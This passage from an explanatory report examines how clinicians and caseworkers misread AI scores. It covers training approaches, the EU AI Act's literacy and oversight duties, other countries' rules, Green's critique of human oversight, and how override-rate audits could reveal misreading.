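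Deciding first took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case against 631, though that difference could also be due to chance. An extra minute matters little for a difficult diagnosis, but it would not be feasible for the breast radiologists who spent less than three minutes on each patient.

Whether or not the procedure improves accuracy, it leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the output. With that record and the eventual diagnosis, a hospital could count how often its staff changed a right answer and how often they kept a wrong one, which ordinary override rates can't show.

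### Which kind of training, and for how long

Training can include general AI literacy, facts about a particular tool, and practice on cases where the tool is known to have been right or wrong. The nurse who misread the 7 would learn something different from each kind of training.

| Kind of training | What the nurse would learn | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | A score is a prediction and may be wrong | Clerc and colleagues' workshop for pupils, which improved how they questioned a chatbot |
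| Facts about the tool | The scale stops at 10, and a 7 means calling a doctor | Mozannar and colleagues' information card, which every participant saw |
| Practice with known errors | When a 7 deserves doubt, for instance because a sensor has slipped | Mozannar and colleagues' lessons, which helped with photographs but not with questions |

Practice has the best support, though the evidence comes from people who were not doing their own jobs. The results from the French pupils give general training some support, but the Pakistani physicians remained quite vulnerable even after 20 hours of it. The plainest remedy for interpretation bias is to tell people what the particular output means. This is inexpensive, but no trial here tests it directly. The case for it rests on related evidence, such as the experiments in which physicians read a test result far more accurately when the figures were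 shown as counts or as a graphic.

Training could use wrong outputs as teaching material. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends that clinicians practice on simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, make a first assessment without the tool, and pause whenever its output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. The review did not test these recommendations. A course could borrow the method of the Qazi trials by planting errors in practice cases and then showing physicians which ones they had missed. It would also need plenty of correct advice, or physicians might simply learn to distrust the tool. Medical schools have begun to try similar training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't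 do and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

How long these effects last is largely unknown. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after two days and called for longer studies. Mozannar's team also left long-term effects to future research. The Brazilian figures cover a year, but they don't measure understanding. Allegheny County's screeners remembered little of their training after several years, and the county had also changed the tool by then.

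Few hospitals or agencies can train all their staff at once, so they could find out more with little extra effort by choosing at random which wards or offices are trained first. Before the rest are trained, and again six months later, staff in both groups could look at a few real outputs from their own tool and say what event each one predicts, how likely it is and what they would do. Most of the outputs should be right and some wrong, and the cases should come from old records so that the answers don't affect any patient or claimant.

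## Legal duties on training and oversight

As of December 2026, European Union law requires organisations to support AI literacy among staff who use AI. The EU's more specific rules, on interpreting and overriding high-risk systems, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Elsewhere, governments mostly set rules for their own agencies, and health authorities regulate software makers and issue guidance for hospitals. Most of these rules call for training or supervision, but few call for proof that staff interpret outputs correctly.

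### The EU duty to support AI literacy

The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, places duties on providers, which make AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers office chatbots as well as fraud scores. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened Article 4 from 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together.

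| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the employer's measures | "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level each person must reach | A "sufficient" level, which the Act did not define | No duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| What the employer must consider | Staff's knowledge and training, the setting, and the people affected | The same |
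| Help from public authorities | None required by this article | The European Commission must publish practical examples, and member states must support employers |

Suppose the nurse who misread the 7 worked in an EU hospital. Under the old wording, an inspector could have argued that a ward where nobody knew the scale lacked a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new wording, the nurse's mistake doesn't by itself put the hospital in breach, but the inspector can still ask what the hospital did to teach its staff and why those measures left out the scale of a tool nurses use on every shift.

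The words "to their best extent" already made Article 4 a duty of effort, so the change is smaller than it may look. A benefits office that does nothing is in breach under either version. One that sends its data analysts and caseworkers to the same general webinar may also struggle to show that it considered what each group knows and whom their decisions affect.

The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for the change. Organisations had told lawmakers that a strict duty would not suit every provider and deployer, and there was evidence that it burdened smaller businesses in particular. The weaker duty also covers large hospitals and national benefits agencies, to which neither reason applies very well.

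The European Commission's guidance is more demanding than the wording of the law. Its *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the amendment, says that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), a legal blog's summary of that guidance, adds that people who check an AI system's decisions need AI literacy more than other staff do, because nobody can genuinely oversee a system without understanding it. The Commission also collects examples of training from employers, but its *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that copying one does not automatically count as compliance.

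Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from a European policy institute, proposes dividing staff into three tiers by how they work with AI, regardless of seniority. Everyone would learn which systems the organisation uses and what can go wrong. People whose jobs require a particular system would also learn its limits and how to interpret and verify its outputs. Those who operate or oversee a high-risk system would have their competence assessed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. The nurse would belong at least in the second tier, so the employer would keep records of the nurse's training in the specific tool. Article 4 does not require employers to adopt this framework.

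Penalties for breaching Article 4 are uncertain. National market surveillance authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, but Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's list of fines leaves out AI literacy, which he called a strange way to create an obligation. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement, and these may include warnings as well as fines, so the consequences can differ between countries.

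The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, fine operators under its direct supervision for breaching any applicable provision, including provisions missing from the original list. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this supervision covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers, so the AI Office may be able to fine organisations that use chatbots as well as the companies that make them.

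### High-risk systems

The Act imposes further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that help decide who is entitled to public benefits, tools that prioritise emergency calls, and AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot usually falls outside this class, so if staff in an EU agency used one to draft a briefing, as West Midlands Police did, the agency's main training duty would probably be the weaker one in Article 4.

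| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Supply instructions and make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, question and override it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign trained overseers with authority, follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs |

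None of these three articles applies yet. The amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as benefits decisions. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the articles apply from 2 August 2028.

The rules will generally cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency could therefore keep using the same scoring model until then without being subject to these duties, and a private hospital that never significantly changes an old system might avoid them altogether.

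Article 13 requires a system's instructions to cover its purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. This would help the caseworker who sees a score of 7, because the provider would have to explain that the score ranks claims by how closely they resemble past overpayments.

Accurate instructions can still lead to a misreading. A provider can report a tool's sensitivity and specificity, but the positive predictive value also depends on the base rate in each hospital, so the hospital has to calculate it and pass it on. Article 13 does not require the hospital to do this, although Article 26 requires it to monitor how the system performs.

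### What an overseer must be able to do

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias and treats correct interpretation as a separate requirement. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when something goes wrong
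- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Distinguishing misreading from automation bias is useful because explaining an output may correct the first but not the second. Awareness alone may also do little to reduce automation bias, since wrong recommendations still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their course.

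Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should remember that they may trust an output too much, but the article does not mention that they may also dismiss a correct one. A hospital that based its training on this wording could warn doctors repeatedly about automation bias and never tell them how often their colleagues reject good advice. The article's third item, correct interpretation of the output, covers both errors in principle.

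The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in it. Authority matters as much as training because staff who spot a mistake, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt, may be unable to stop it.

It is less clear whom a deployer has to train. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise oversight, so a hospital might appoint one quality manager to oversee its sepsis model. The manager would need training under Article 26, while the nurses who read the alerts might be covered only by Article 4. Because interpretation bias arises when the nurses read the alerts, this arrangement could comply with the wording of the law but leave much of the problem unaddressed. A hospital could avoid this by treating everyone who acts on the alerts as part of its oversight.

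SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives the maximum fine for breaching these rules as €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* applies this maximum to deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers. However, each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A member state could therefore fine a private clinic but not a public hospital for the same failure.

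### Rules for public agencies outside the EU

Interface describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding duty on AI literacy across the whole economy. Other governments have concentrated on schools, voluntary courses and their own staff. The United Kingdom, for example, aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030 and offers free courses that lead to a digital badge, but employers have no legal duty to take part.

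In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to make sure that people who operate "high-impact" AI have enough training to interpret and act on its output. Agencies had a year to put this and other minimum practices in place, and were to stop using any system that did not meet them unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memorandum sets no fines and binds only federal agencies, so it covers a veterans' hospital but not a county child welfare hotline.

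Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, tied training to how seriously a system could affect people. It set four levels:

| Level of impact | Training rule in the directive's earlier versions |
|---|---|
| I (lowest) | None |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III | Documentation and completed training courses |
| IV (highest) | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

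At the two highest levels, a person also had to make the final decision. The scale usefully concentrates training where mistakes do the most harm. Even at the top level, though, an agency verified only that staff had completed a course, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a test of what they think a score means.

British central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They must state in each record how staff use the tool's output in a decision and what training staff need. Journalists and claimants can check these statements, but the standard does not oblige departments to provide good training.

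Australia's first policy on AI in government, from September 2024, strongly recommended but did not require basic AI training for all federal staff. A revised policy took effect in December 2025. Such basic training would probably have done little about Robodebt, because the misleading figure there was an average of someone's pay.

### Health care

Health regulators mostly regulate the software and leave hospitals to decide how to train staff to use it. In the United States, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance describes for software makers which products the agency intends to regulate, and does not require hospitals to train anyone.

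The exemption assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians could read the passages behind an LLM's answers, but passages that seemed relevant still led many of them away from the right answer. A maker can meet a requirement to show the basis without testing whether doctors interpret it correctly.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends role-specific training, local monitoring of tools' performance, and confidential reporting of safety events. These reports could help fill the gap in incident databases if the reporting form includes a question about what the user thought the output meant. The guidance was voluntary when it was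 published, so hospitals could ignore it without risking their accreditation.

In England, the health service's clinical safety standards have required organisations to assess the risks of health software before they deploy it, under the supervision of a clinician trained as a safety officer. Such an assessment could find hazards like a misleading scale. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on software that drafts consultation notes also called for user training and for clinicians to check the drafts. However, a busy doctor can approve a draft in a few seconds without reading it, and the record will look the same as if the doctor had read it.

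### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many of these rules depend on a person catching the tool's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people usually can't, and that requiring them to try can make a bad tool look safe. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement in a particular decision, such as a judge choosing whether to follow a risk score. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals, and found three approaches to oversight.

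| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything |
| Stress that staff may disagree with the tool | 14 | Staff often disagree in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None defines "meaningful", and what they ask for is hard to achieve or unlikely to help |

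The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, is the best-known example of the first approach. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A benefits agency can avoid the rule by having an official confirm each result. Regulators have tried to close this gap. The UK's data protection authority, for instance, advises that a decision still counts as automated if a person has rubber-stamped it. But it can be hard for a regulator to distinguish a rubber stamp from a real review, since both may consist of one click.

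Green's evidence that people check algorithms poorly comes from laboratory studies, courts and policing. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. This looks a lot like interpretation bias, since the officers overestimated the positive predictive value of a match. The error was different among US judges, who regularly departed from risk scores but often did so to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release.

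His second point is that the promise of oversight protects the tool from criticism. When a defendant challenged the use of a risk score in sentencing, Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that the score was imperfect but allowed it on the condition that judges use their discretion. Indiana's supreme court reasoned similarly. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services argued that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement. If that judgement fails, the worker who accepted the score may take the blame, while the people who bought and approved the tool cite the rule requiring a human check.

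### How far the argument holds

There is good evidence against the claim that people can't check these tools' output. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's hotline staff compensated for many scores that were too low. The later trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence, because children came to less harm when trained teams could see a risk score, although the teams did not simply follow it. Chest radiologists at a large US hospital also went back to the scan to check each unexpected mark before accepting or rejecting it.

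In each of these successes, the staff could check the output against something else, such as a caller's account or an older scan, and had enough time to do it. Breast radiologists in the same hospital, with under three minutes per patient, mostly dismissed the tool's marks. Even the Allegheny staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. The evidence therefore shows that oversight can work, but it does not support a law that assumes oversight works wherever an agency assigns someone to do it.

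Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, rather than handing decisions over to software. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

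The first stage seems well worth adopting, because it would make an agency test its own staff with its own tool before real cases depend on them. The second stage could be slow, and a small council might lack the money or expertise for a convincing study. Delay also does harm if the tool is good, as the Colorado results suggest. One compromise would be to allow a limited, closely monitored trial and require the evidence before wider use.

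The AI Act contains a weaker version of the first stage. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how people will oversee it. It does not require them to show that this oversight catches errors.

### Evidence on compliance

Little is known about whether employers comply with these duties. Regulators could not enforce Article 4 until August 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems have not started. The survey in which 95 percent of British GPs reported no employer training in generative AI dates from January 2025, and EU law does not cover most of them.

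IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act, describes recurring gaps among deployers of high-risk systems, including the belief that compliance is the vendor's job. The writer argues that a deployer will need evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system. The account is plausible, but it comes from one adviser's clients, so it can't show how common the gaps are.

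Inspectors will also struggle to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Interface reports a related gap in training. A review of AI literacy tests found that the validated ones were designed for students and the general public, not for workplaces. Interface therefore recommends developing a sound test before any certificate, since a certificate without one could become a box-ticking exercise.

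### Records that could reveal misreading

The record agencies most often have is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. By itself, it is weak evidence of how well staff catch errors. If two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and staff in both override 100, both have an override rate of 10%, even if one office rejected all the wrong recommendations and the other rejected only right ones.

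| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 180 |

Both offices override the tool in 10 percent of cases. Office A makes fewer than the 100 mistakes it would make by always following the tool, while Office B makes more. Office B's figures are consistent with staff overriding cases at random. A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart.

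To distinguish them, an agency has to find out which recommendations were right. It could ask experienced colleagues to judge a random sample of cases in which staff followed or overrode the tool. These colleagues should not see the tool's output. The sample should include people the tool did not flag, or the audit will miss those whom staff wrongly took to be safe. In child welfare, where there may be no single right answer, the reviewers could assess whether the worker considered the relevant facts.

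An audit like this finds bad decisions but may not show why they were made. To learn why, the agency also needs to record what the worker saw on the screen, how the worker interpreted it and when the worker was last trained on that version of the tool. In a small random share of cases, staff could answer a short question about what they took the tool's output to mean, which would add little to their workload.

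Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A score like Allegheny's predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could not compare most of those predictions with what happened.

Once Article 26 applies, public authorities in the EU will be barred from using high-risk systems that are not in the EU database. Deployers will also have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, so a claimant can discover that a score exists and ask what it means. Such a register would be more useful if each entry gave the prediction target, the share of flags that prove correct locally and the training that staff receive. An agency that could not fill in those fields would learn that its staff don't have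 this information either.

Monitoring can distort workers' decisions, as the pressure on Allegheny's screeners showed. If managers examine only overrides, a worker can avoid questions by agreeing with the tool. Giving equal scrutiny to cases where the worker agreed with the tool would remove that incentive.
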